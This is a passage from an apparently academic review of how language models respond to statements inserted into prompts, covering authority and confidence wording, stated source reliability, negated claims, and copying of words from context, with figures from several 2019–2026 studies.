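Studies disagree about whether a claim of expertise makes a statement more persuasive. Seo and colleagues found that average accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points depending on whether users called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or non-experts. Ni found that naming a professor instead of another participant added about 10 points to the error rate, or 25 with a false explanation.

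The rest of the sentence probably explains much of the disagreement. All three of Seo and colleagues' expertise wordings contain "I think the answer is X", so the expert sounds unsure. When they wrote "An expert in this area said the answer is X" instead, accuracy fell by 16 points if X was wrong, the second-largest drop of all 21 wordings. Ni's figures also suggest that hedging can hide the effect of authority. When the note came after the options and gave no explanation, the professor's advantage over the participant was 7 points with hedged wording and 28 with plain wording.

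The same problem affects comparisons between outside sources and users. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added "According to the verified source, the answer is X" to trivia questions, where X was wrong. In seven of the eight models they tested, this changed 45 to 88 per cent of correct answers to X. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost never changed its answer. A user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer had less influence on most of the models. But "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified", so the gap may reflect confidence as well as who was speaking.

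Kumar and Chopra also varied how authoritative the source sounded. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the verified source changed the most, but the two intermediate wordings did not always rank in the expected order. In one control experiment, a neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9 per cent of answers, so an extra sentence alone cannot explain the effect.

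EoBench has the same pattern for outside sources. Appeals to authorities, such as "According to the World Factbook", ranked significantly higher than chance, and reports of someone's belief, such as "My brother believes", ranked significantly lower. Sources can matter, but the type of authority may matter less. Ni found a difference of less than 2 points between the professor and the session organiser, who had no stated expertise but might have the answer key.

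### Reliability stated as a number

Words such as "probably" and "expert" have no fixed likelihood ratio, which makes it hard to say whether a model gives them too much weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided this problem by telling models how often a source was right. Their questions had four options. If a source gives the correct answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the likelihood ratio for its answer is:

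likelihood ratio = r ÷ [ (1 − r) ÷ 3 ] = 3r ÷ (1 − r)

A source that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than guessing, so the ratio is 1 and its answer should change nothing. A source that is right 95 per cent of the time has a ratio of 57. One that is right 5 per cent of the time has a ratio of about 0.16, so its recommendation is evidence against the option it names.

Guo and colleagues ran each question hundreds of times to estimate the probability of every answer. According to Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should multiply the odds of the recommended answer by 361 (an increase of 5.89 in log-odds). It multiplied them by only about 4 in a small Qwen 3.5 model (1.46 in log-odds) and about 1.5 in a small Gemma 4 model (0.40).

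Both models also moved towards the recommended answer when the source was only guessing, and even when its stated accuracy was zero. A professor's note that "the answer is not (X)" lowered the log-odds of X by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so both models could move away from an answer. But they apparently did not treat a low accuracy figure as a sign that the recommended answer was probably wrong.

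Descriptions in words had a similar flaw. A recommendation from the user's dog raised the log-odds by at least 2 in both models, a likelihood ratio of 7 or more, which is close to the ratio of 9 used above for a person who says "probably". Even "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44. A professor had more influence than a friend or a dog, which had nearly the same influence.

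The models did follow Bayes' rule in one respect. For answers with prior probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the log-odds changed by about the same amount on average whatever the prior, as they should for a source of fixed reliability. The models therefore responded sensibly to their prior uncertainty but gave the source the wrong weight. They had only about 2 billion parameters, and much larger models may be better at using an accuracy figure.

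A source's reliability is different from how likely the source considers a claim. A careful forecaster may report a 55 per cent chance, while an unreliable one reports 95. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes prompts that vary the two separately. Each prompt gives the accuracy of a source's past reports, either 95 or 55 per cent, and the source's estimate of the probability of the next outcome, from 0.05 to 0.95. A model that weighs testimony should move towards the estimate, and further if the source is more reliable. A similar test with remembered facts could combine a source's track record with a statement such as "I am 70 per cent sure that the capital of Slovenia is Oz".

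### Weighing testimony or reacting to words

A model could adopt confident statements more often without judging how likely they are to be true. In its training text, an answer introduced by a phrase such as "the correct answer is" presumably tends to be repeated later. Learning this association would be enough to make the model repeat the answer, regardless of who gave it or how reliable they had been.

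Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and found that expressions of certainty were more common in questions than in answers. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help often write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", so a model trained on such posts could associate "I'm sure" with someone who does not know the answer. This might explain why expressions of certainty lowered GPT-3's accuracy, although the counts do not prove it.

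Small changes in wording can have large effects, which also points towards association. Awuni and colleagues found that one paraphrase of a message in Twi, a language of Ghana, cut Qwen3-8B's adoption of the wrong answer from 70.8 to 4.2 per cent. "Suppose London is the capital of France" gives no evidence that London is the capital, but such suppositions were among the wordings that models in EoBench followed significantly more than chance. The models may have been answering as if the supposition were true, which is reasonable but does not involve weighing testimony.

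In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested how models use new information to judge a different claim. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked for the probability of the original claim before and after. Repeating the new sentence would not answer the question, so simple copying cannot explain the results.

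All 15 combinations of model and settings moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points larger when the prompt presented the information as something learned than when it presented it as hearsay, as we would expect if models give less weight to hearsay. But in several of the models, hearsay also led to more changes in the wrong direction, which lower trust alone would not explain. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, because it reverses small changes more easily than large ones.

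Kumar and Chopra tested whether the tone of a verified-source note could explain its influence, since such notes sound positive as well as authoritative. They found that the pattern of activity inside the models associated with a source's endorsement barely overlapped with the patterns for emotional tone. Removing the tone patterns did not reduce adoption of the wrong answer. Emotional tone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a learned association with the word "verified" remains possible.

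Models usually rank wordings sensibly, giving less weight to doubtful statements than to confident ones and less to relatives than to reference books. Jhang's results show that they can also use a reported fact in further reasoning. But the weight they give a statement depends too much on its phrasing and, in the small models that Guo and colleagues tested, too little on the source's track record.

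A more direct test would separate the confident word from the claim, as in "It will definitely rain tomorrow. The capital of Slovenia is Oz." If adoption rises as much as it does after "The capital of Slovenia is definitely Oz", the word itself is causing the increase. The reverse test would give a good reason for confidence without using confident words, as in "I looked at three atlases this morning, and the capital of Slovenia is Oz." A model that weighs testimony should respond more to the atlases than to the word "definitely" in a sentence about rain.

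## Negated statements

A negated statement such as "The capital of Slovenia is not Oz" rules out an answer by naming it. A model that understands the sentence should become less likely to answer "Oz" and otherwise change very little. But mentioning "Oz" can also make the model more likely to give that answer. Comparing negated statements with plain ones therefore helps to separate the effect of a statement's meaning from the effect of its words. The word "not" does affect most models, but often too weakly to determine their answer.

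### What a denial should change

Suppose a reader gives answer Y probability p, then accepts that Y is wrong. Y's probability falls to zero, so the probabilities of the other answers must rise by a total of p. The denial gives no reason to favour any of them, so the reader keeps their proportions the same by dividing each one by 1 − p.

The persuasion score, which measures how much the whole set of answer probabilities changes, then takes a simple form. Y contributes nothing, because its new probability is zero. Every other answer has grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p), so it contributes its new probability times the logarithm of that factor. The new probabilities add up to 1, which leaves:

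score for accepting "is not Y" = −ln(1 − p)

A reader who instead accepts "is Y" moves all the probability to Y, and the score is −ln p. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example with three possible capitals.

| Stated answer | Prior probability | Score for accepting "is" | Score for accepting "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oz | 0.01 | 4.61 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Maribor | 0.09 | 2.41 nats | 0.09 nats |
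| Ljubljana | 0.90 | 0.11 nats | 2.30 nats |

Accepting "is Oz" changes the answers about 460 times as much as accepting "is not Oz". A denial has a large effect only if it rules out an answer the reader thought likely.

A reader who doubts the speaker would lower the probability of Oz only part of the way to zero, and the score would be even smaller than 0.01. A much larger score after "is not Oz" must have some other cause. Suppose the model gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.60, Maribor 0.10 and Oz 0.30. The score is then 0.79 nats, nearly 80 times the correct value, because the model has raised the probability of the answer it should have ruled out. The score could also rise because the extra sentence changes how the model begins its reply.

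People seldom deny things that nobody believes, so denying an answer can suggest that it was a serious candidate. "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" is worth saying because many people think that it is. A reader told that the capital is not Oz might reasonably conclude that Oz is a real city that others confuse with the capital, but "Oz" would still not be a sensible answer to "What is the capital of Australia?"

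Closed questions differ because a denial can settle them. After "The capital of Slovenia is not Oz", the open question still has many possible answers, but the answer to "Is Oz the capital of Slovenia?" is "no". If the model's probabilities are consistent, it gave "no" a probability of 0.99 before the denial, and the correct score is again 0.01 nats. An inconsistent model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.60, perhaps because it tends to answer "yes", should change by 0.92 nats.

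Asking about the real capital gives a different result.

| Question | Score for accepting "is Oz" | Score for accepting "is not Oz" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital? | 4.61 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Is Oz the capital? | 4.61 nats, towards "yes" | 0.01 nats, towards "no" |
| Is Ljubljana the capital? | 2.30 nats, towards "no" | 0.0005 nats, towards "yes" |

For the last question, ruling out Oz should make "yes" very slightly more likely. If "not" simply makes the model more likely to say "no", "yes" will become less likely instead. A researcher can test for this by also asking "Is the capital somewhere other than Oz?", to which the right answer after the denial is "yes".

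### Why a difference in persuasion scores is hard to interpret

Du and colleagues compared the persuasion scores of negated and plain statements for each of their 122 relations. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores differed significantly for 88 per cent of relations with closed questions and 74 per cent with open ones. Negated statements had higher scores for some relations and lower scores for others. The results were similarly mixed in the other Pythia models.

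These results show that "not" made a difference, since both statements would have the same score if the word had no effect, but they cannot show whether the model interpreted it correctly. If the negated statement scores lower, the model may have correctly ruled out the stated answer, or it may have adopted that answer slightly less often than after a plain statement. If the negated statement scores higher, the model may have become more likely to give the denied answer, or it may have started its reply differently. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only the size of a change, not its direction.

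Negated statements scored higher than plain ones in some cases and lower in others, which counts against correct reading. Denying an answer should change its probability more than affirming it only if its prior probability is above one half. Most answers in the test were presumably much less likely than that, so a model that accepted both kinds of statement should have scored higher on the plain ones almost everywhere.

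On closed questions, the scores may also reflect the suspected habit of answering "no" after any "not". This habit would move the model away from its original "yes" even when the statement denies something else. The smallest of the six models, with 70 million parameters, was the most sensitive to the difference between negated and plain statements. It is also the least likely to understand the sentences, so it was more likely reacting to the word "not" than to their meaning.

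They also do not say that the test was limited to statements about the entity in question. If they used all 200 negated and 200 plain statements, only two of each mentioned that entity, and most of the comparison involved sentences about other entities, such as "The capital of Norway is not Lima". Computing a targeted score for the denied answer from only the relevant statements would avoid both problems.

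### How often models favour the denied answer

Fouilhé and colleagues used a directional measure. They recorded whether each Pythia model gave the stated capital a higher probability than the real one, both after a plain statement such as "The capital of Slovenia is Lima" and after its negation, "The capital of Slovenia is not Lima". They ran 2,000 prompts in each condition, and repeated the test with 128 tokens of filler between the statement and the question. The two figures in each cell of the table are the percentages of prompts on which the model favoured the stated capital, first after the plain statement and then after the negated one.

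| Pythia model | No filler | Passage about plant cells | True statements about other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96 → 97 | 93 → 94 | 70 → 76 |
| 410 million | 89 → 81 | 90 → 84 | 49 → 46 |
| 1 billion | 84 → 68 | 70 → 51 | 52 → 40 |
| 1.4 billion | 47 → 27 | 95 → 83 | 34 → 26 |
| 2.8 billion | 29 → 9 | 93 → 64 | 41 → 20 |
| 6.9 billion | 54 → 23 | 81 → 52 | 36 → 24 |
| 12 billion | 51 → 9 | 62 → 26 | 31 → 19 |

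In prompts without filler, "not" had no useful effect on the smallest model, which favoured the denied capital 97 per cent of the time. In the largest model, it cut the rate from 51 to 9 per cent. The effect generally grew with model size, although larger models also have better knowledge of the real capitals, which makes a false one easier to reject.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model favoured the denied capital on 9 per cent of prompts when the question immediately followed the denial, but on 64 per cent when a filler passage about plant cells separated them. "Not" lowered the rate by 29 points with the filler and by 20 points without it. The filler raised the model's preference for the stated capital by more than the denial reduced it.

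#### Is the denied answer still more likely than before?

A fall from 51 to 9 per cent shows that a denial is less persuasive than an assertion. The statement works as a denial only if the rate is also lower than it would be with no statement at all. Fouilhé and colleagues did not report that comparison for these prompts, but their recall checks allow a rough one.

With no statement in the prompt, every model favoured the right answer over a random wrong one at least half the time. The models should therefore favour a wrong capital in at most 50 per cent of comparisons, but the three smallest favoured the denied capital more often than that. Models of at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85 per cent of capitals, so they should favour a wrong one at most about 15 per cent of the time. After a denial, the 1.4-billion-parameter model favoured the denied capital 27 per cent of the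 time, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model did so 23 per cent of the time.

Telling the models that a city was not the capital probably made five of the seven favour that city more often than they would have with no statement. The other two favoured it 9 per cent of the time, which could be above or below their normal rate. The estimate is rough because the recall checks worded the question differently.

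Better evidence would come from recording the probability of the denied answer itself. A preference between two cities can change because the real capital has become more likely, even if the denied one has not become less so. Four prompts would be enough for each country:

- no statement;
- "The capital of Slovenia is not Lima";
- "The capital of Norway is not Lima";
- "The capital of Slovenia is Lima".

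If Lima is less likely after the denial about Slovenia than with no statement, the denial has worked. If Lima is more likely than with no statement but less likely than after the sentence about Norway, "not" has offset only part of the increase from mentioning Lima.

The probabilities of wrong answers can be tiny, so logarithms are more useful here than percentages. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, give a suitable formula, which also handles answers of several tokens:

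change = average over tokens of [ ln P(token | statement, question) − ln P(token | question) ]

Each probability is also conditioned on the earlier tokens of the same answer. Liu and Chu used the formula to measure how much a sentence in the prompt raises the probability of that same sentence as a reply. The formula would give a negative value for "Lima" after a denial if the model had taken the denial as evidence against Lima.

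*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 prompts containing instructions such as "do not mention X" and reported that the forbidden word usually became more likely immediately after the instruction. One of its measures compares the instruction with a matched prompt that omits it, which is the right kind of control. But its main charts compare the word's probability immediately after the instruction with its probability after the same instruction and a very long text. That difference may partly reflect how recently the word appeared rather than the prohibition itself.

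*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compares prompts that mention a concept, forbid it or leave it out, using simple classifiers trained to detect the concept from the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The classifiers picked up a stronger signal of the concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt left it out. At the last token, however, this signal peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while the signal for a mentioned concept stayed strong. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that forbidding a word differs from negating a claim, since "not dangerous" changes what is being claimed, while "do not mention danger" restricts what the model may write. The two may involve different processes, so the results are only indirect evidence about negated statements.

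### Invented entities, modals and conditionals

Results from small base models do not reliably show how well models that follow instructions handle negation. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested two versions of GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and replaced the real entities with invented ones to prevent this. One passage contained the statement "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights", and the question was what they fought for.

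They rewrote each passage in five ways that stopped it from answering the question:

- negation ("did not fight");
- an expression of strong doubt ("It is unlikely that");
- a modal verb ("might have fought");
- an if-clause ("If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights");
- the result of an unreal condition ("would have fought").

The prompt told the model to reply "None" if the passage contained no answer, so "None" was the correct reply to all five. All the models except Mixtral handled simple negation fairly well, though slightly less well than plain statements. "Unlikely" caused more errors in most models, especially LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Accuracy fell sharply for conditionals and even more for modals. A manual check of ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten passages found that in 94.64 per cent of them it had answered as if the modifier were not there.

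The option to reply "None" probably explains part of the difference from Pythia. Someone who learns only that the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights has no answer to give, and the prompt let the model say so. Fouilhé and colleagues, by contrast, compared only the real capital with the denied one.

The scoring is harder to defend for modals than for negation. "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" is weak evidence that they did, so "women's rights" is a reasonable guess at what they fought for, although the passage does not establish it. The strict instruction makes this answer an error, but the same behaviour in a statement-insertion test would count as giving some weight to a hedged statement. The answer is more clearly wrong for conditionals, because "If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights" implies that they did not.

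With real entities, a model could also answer from memory. Basmov and colleagues examined 2,880 responses to passages that either agreed with the model's knowledge or contradicted it. When the passage did not answer the question, the model ignored the modifier in about 48 per cent of the errors. Another kind of error, answering from memory, appeared only with passages that contradicted the model's knowledge. For example, a model was told that the Deutsche Mark "may be" the currency of Germany and answered that the currency was the euro, which is true but does not come from the passage. Such answers made up 69 per cent of the errors on negated passages of this kind.

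Models sometimes gave the right reply for the wrong reason when a passage used modals or conditionals about real entities. Most models tended to reply "None" when a passage conflicted with what they knew, which raised their accuracy on passages that did not answer the question. Invented entities remove this advantage, so they test more clearly whether a model understands the wording.

The models are now old, and each condition had only 50 questions. The results are mainly useful as a warning that a model that handles "not" correctly may still fail on "might have" or "if". Stronger instructions to rely on the passage improved the scores, but the models still did worse on the harder wordings than on negation.

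### Negated questions in recent models

Newer models still make many errors when the question itself contains the negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models in October 2026 with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They took the original questions from six benchmarks covering facts, reasoning and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They counted only cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, had used the term "negation blindness" for such failures, in which the model has the relevant knowledge but misses the reversal.

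| Model | Repeated the original answer to the negated question |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

When the models did change their answer, the new one was usually of the right type, such as another city. The failures were more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer. A model that used its knowledge well would show the opposite pattern, because knowing that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to name a city that isn't.

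The question is also odd, and a model might treat "not" as a typing error and answer as if the word weren't there. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a question can be both and still sound unnatural. An inserted statement such as "The capital of Spain is not Barcelona" is much more ordinary, and models may handle it better.

There is some evidence that models follow denials. The two small models that Guo and colleagues tested became less likely to choose an option when a professor's note ruled it out. Those questions listed all four options, so the denied answer was already in the prompt. Mentioning it again in the note therefore added little, which made the effect of the denial easier to see. An open question about a capital has no such list, so a denial may be the only reason the city becomes a possible answer.

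### How models process "not"

A model can respond to negation internally and still give the wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), using 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair had two candidate answers, one correct for each prompt. They checked whether the model preferred the correct answer and whether adding "not" moved its preference in the right direction.

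The last column of the table gives the accuracy on negated prompts with attention switched off in the later layers, so that the final position can no longer receive information from most of the prompt.

| Model | Correct without "not" | Correct with "not" | Moved in the right direction | Correct with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
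| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Adding "not" almost always moved the models' preference toward the right answer, but they chose it only about half the time. A typical failure was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Zhou and colleagues traced how models handle negation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found two ways they do it and a third process that works against both.

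1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4 of the Llama model, a simple classifier could tell from the activity at that word whether "not" had come before it.
2. Around layer 14, attention carries a new meaning for the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For "not gas" this meaning favours words such as "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favours "America". Zhou and colleagues call this construction.
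3. The same layers also lower the scores of words related to the negated concept, which they call suppression. After "not Europe", for example, words such as "Europeans" become less likely.
4. In later layers, some attention heads respond to the negated word as if "not" were absent. They add support for words that usually go with it, such as "bird" with "fly", and can outweigh the first three steps.

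Zhou and colleagues compared construction with suppression by listing the words that the middle layers raised or lowered most and having another language model label them. In more than 80 per cent of examples, the raised words included some related to the negative meaning, and in more than 30 per cent, the lowered words included some related to the negated concept. Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger role, but the counts measure how often each process left recognizable words, not how much it contributed to the answer.

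Switching off late attention provides stronger evidence because it tests a cause directly. It raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, since Zhou and colleagues reported the best result across all possible starting layers. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the late layers do not explain every failure.

Yoon and colleagues found a different balance when they studied questions about particular facts, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. Negation weakened the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that support answers of the same general type. Some components then promoted a default replacement, such as Paris for a question about capitals. The model did not reliably use the original answer to determine what to exclude. When the default replacement was itself the original answer, the model was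 especially likely to repeat it.

The different materials may explain much of the disagreement. "Not a gas" has natural alternatives in "liquid" and "solid", so a model can give it a useful meaning, whereas "not Madrid" leaves nearly every other city in the world possible. A denial in a statement-insertion test is closer to "not Madrid", and a model may depend more on suppression to handle it.

In the models Yoon and colleagues studied, suppression also occurred when the models failed, but it was weaker. When Gemma went on to change its answer, negation reduced the share of attention that one attention head gave to words such as "Spain" from 36 to 9 per cent. When Gemma repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38 to 17 per cent. Strengthening the changes in a selected group of components corrected about 41 per cent of these failures. Yoon and colleagues then trained the model to make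 larger corrections when it was more confident in its original answer. This raised the share of changed answers from 58 to 97 per cent on the benchmark used for training and from 47 to 85 per cent on the other five.

A changed answer is weak evidence that a model has understood a denial. If the model replies "Paris" after "The capital of Spain is not Madrid", it may be giving the answer it usually substitutes for Madrid. Denying Paris as well would show whether the model can exclude that answer too.

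A model that still answers "Madrid" may instead have understood the denial but rejected it as false. An invented country with two possible capitals avoids this problem: "The capital of Zorland is either Lima or Oslo. It is not Lima." Both cities appear in the prompt, the model has no memorised answer, and only Oslo is correct. Swapping the cities and their order would cancel any general preference for one name or position.

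### Combining negation with stated confidence

Most studies vary either confidence or polarity, but *SWAYed by False Premises* varies both. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) varies how confidently a message asserts a false answer, from "Could the correct answer be" to "The answer is definitely", and these wordings affirm the answer. Basmov and colleagues come closer to varying both, because their passages use "It is unlikely that", which expresses doubt and negation together. GPT-3.5 tended to treat this phrase like "not", while GPT-4 and Mixtral treated it more like "might have". The passages don't include "definitely not" or "probably not", so the results cannot separate the effects of confidence and polarity.

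Confidence should have opposite effects in affirmed and negated statements. The table uses the same invented likelihood ratios as the discussion of testimony (9, 30 and 99), but a denial divides the odds by the ratio instead of multiplying them by it.

| Statement | Probability of Y if it was 0.01 | Probability of Y if it was 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely Y | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Y | 0.23 | 0.996 |
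| Probably Y | 0.08 | 0.988 |
| Probably not Y | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Not Y | 0.0003 | 0.23 |
| Definitely not Y | 0.0001 | 0.08 |

If a model understands both "definitely" and "not", adding "definitely" should make Y more likely in an affirmed statement and less likely in a negated one. If "definitely" merely draws attention to whatever follows it, Y should become more likely in both. Testing negated statements can therefore distinguish the two explanations, which make the same prediction for affirmed statements.

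How visible the difference is depends on the prior probability of Y. When Y is implausible, all three denials leave its probability close to zero, so a test would find no effect of confidence even if the model interpreted every denial correctly. Tests of denials therefore need an answer with a high prior probability, while tests of affirmed statements need one with a low prior probability. If the prior is near one half, as in the example with two possible capitals, the probability has room to rise or fall.

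Word order also affects the meaning of a negated statement. "The capital is definitely not Lima" is a confident denial, but "The capital is not definitely Lima" means only that the答案 is uncertain, so Lima could still be correct. A template that inserts "not" and "definitely" in a fixed order could therefore produce a sentence whose meaning differs from the one the researcher intended to test.

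## Separating copying and reporting from acceptance

A model that answers "Lima" after reading "The capital of Slovenia is Lima" may do so for three reasons, which can combine. It may be copying, because words that have just appeared in a prompt become more likely in the reply. It may be reporting, which means answering as if the question were about what the text states. Or it may have accepted the claim and now treat Lima as the capital. Researchers can test for copying by changing the text around the answer word, and for reporting by changing the instruction.

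### Copying a single word

In an early test, Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. They took sentences that BERT completed correctly, such as "Birds can ...", and put one wrong word and a question mark in front: "Talk? Birds can ...". BERT's answer changed from "fly" to "talk", even though the added word made no claim that BERT could report or accept.

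BERT's error rate depended heavily on which word came before the statement. In the largest set, of 7,034 facts, it got 22 per cent wrong after a random word ("Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ..."), 48 per cent after a word that correctly answered the same question about something else ("Somalia?"), and 60 per cent after a wrong answer that it had already ranked highly ("Prussia?"). A control that uses random words will therefore underestimate how strongly a model copies a plausible answer.

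### Contextual entrainment

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in newer models and named it contextual entrainment, the rise in probability of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" with and without a short text in front, and measured how much the text raised the score of a word it contained.

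| Kind of text | Example | Word measured |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random word | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The score is a logit, the number a model gives each word before converting the scores into probabilities. Raising one word's logit by 1 multiplies its probability relative to any word with an unchanged logit by about 2.7. The next table gives the average rise for three kinds of text.

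| Model | Related | Irrelevant | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.23 | 4.59 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.10 | 3.05 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.63 | 3.84 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.08 | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.43 | 4.58 | 4.33 |

Every rise in probability was statistically significant, even for random words unrelated to the question. But most of these words started with tiny probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the random word rose about tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.0035, while that of the correct answer fell from 0.38 to 0.34. Copying of this strength will seldom determine the answer unless the word was already fairly likely.

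Counterfactual statements raised the probability of their words more than true ones did. This doesn't show that models believe false claims, because the false statement was about bananas and the question was about mangoes. A model that accepted the claim about bananas would have little reason to say that mangoes are green. The result matters for designing controls, because a true control sentence may produce less copying than a false one.

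Related statements also made the correct answer more likely. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but favoured "Spanish" after a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia. A statement about another entity can therefore clarify the question as well as supply a word to copy.

### Copying in larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how entrainment changes with model size. Unlike Niu and colleagues, they used false statements about the entity in the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the rise in the false answer's logit fell from 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). For random words, the rise grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia models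 showed the same two trends.

Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest model as about four times more resistant to false statements, but logits are logarithms, so the change is much bigger. A rise of 9.69 multiplies the odds of a word by about 16,000, and a rise of 2.30 multiplies them by 10. For random words, the multiplier grew from about 2 to 7. In the largest model, then, a false claim about Germany raised the odds of its answer only slightly more than a random word raised its own odds. The comparison is rough because the two conditions used different words, but it suggests that much of what looks like adoption in such a model could be copying.

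These are older base models. The recent chat models that Jeripity Venkata tested adopted most false sentences, and a copying effect of this size could hardly explain that.

### The attention heads behind copying

Niu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible, in four steps:

1. They attached an on–off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B.
2. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the copied word, while turning off as few heads as possible.
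3. They repeated the search for each of 15 relations, which selected between 3 and 11 per cent of the heads.
4. They tested the selected heads on examples that the search had not used.

For capitals, the search selected 36 heads. Normally, a statement about another country raised the wrong city's average rank among all possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads turned off, the city ranked about 1,290th. The model still did nearly as well on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation, so turning off the heads had not simply broken it.

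The gap between the two logits was 10.76 without a statement, 7.69 with one, and 13.20 with a statement and the heads switched off. Switching off the heads therefore did more than undo the copying. This is unsurprising because the search rewarded any increase in the gap.

Liu and Chu extended the work from words to whole sentences in June 2026. After the prompt "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?", the sentence "Paris is part of France" became a more likely reply, although it does not answer the question. Across six models, the average log-probability per token of repeated sentences rose by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. Switching off a shared set of 2 to 4 per cent of the heads reduced the rise to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01.

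#### Are the heads specific to each relation?

Niu and colleagues found different heads for different relations, such as capitals and currencies, and concluded that the heads are specific to a relation. But when they ran the search for capitals five times, any two runs shared only 32 to 55 per cent of the heads that either had selected. Some of the differences between relations may therefore come from randomness in the search.

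In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (October 2026), Zheng and Shi tested directly whether different relations share the attention heads used for copying. They used 19 relations and prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", and selected 80 heads for each relation and another 80 from a mixture of all the relations. The mixed set worked slightly better on average than the single-relation sets. Heads chosen for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that copying depends on a shared core of heads plus others that matter more for particular relations.

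They report that 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set also appeared in at least one single-relation set. Most of this overlap would be expected by chance, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would include about 63 of the 80. Better evidence is that a single-relation set shared 33 heads with the mixed set on average, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

A shared core of copying heads is useful for statement-insertion tests because a researcher could switch those heads off and insert "The capital of Slovenia is Lima" again. If the model still answered "Lima", copying through those heads could not be the main cause.

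### Subtracting the copying

Most researchers will find it easier to change the prompt than the model. Three changes help to estimate how much of an effect is copying:

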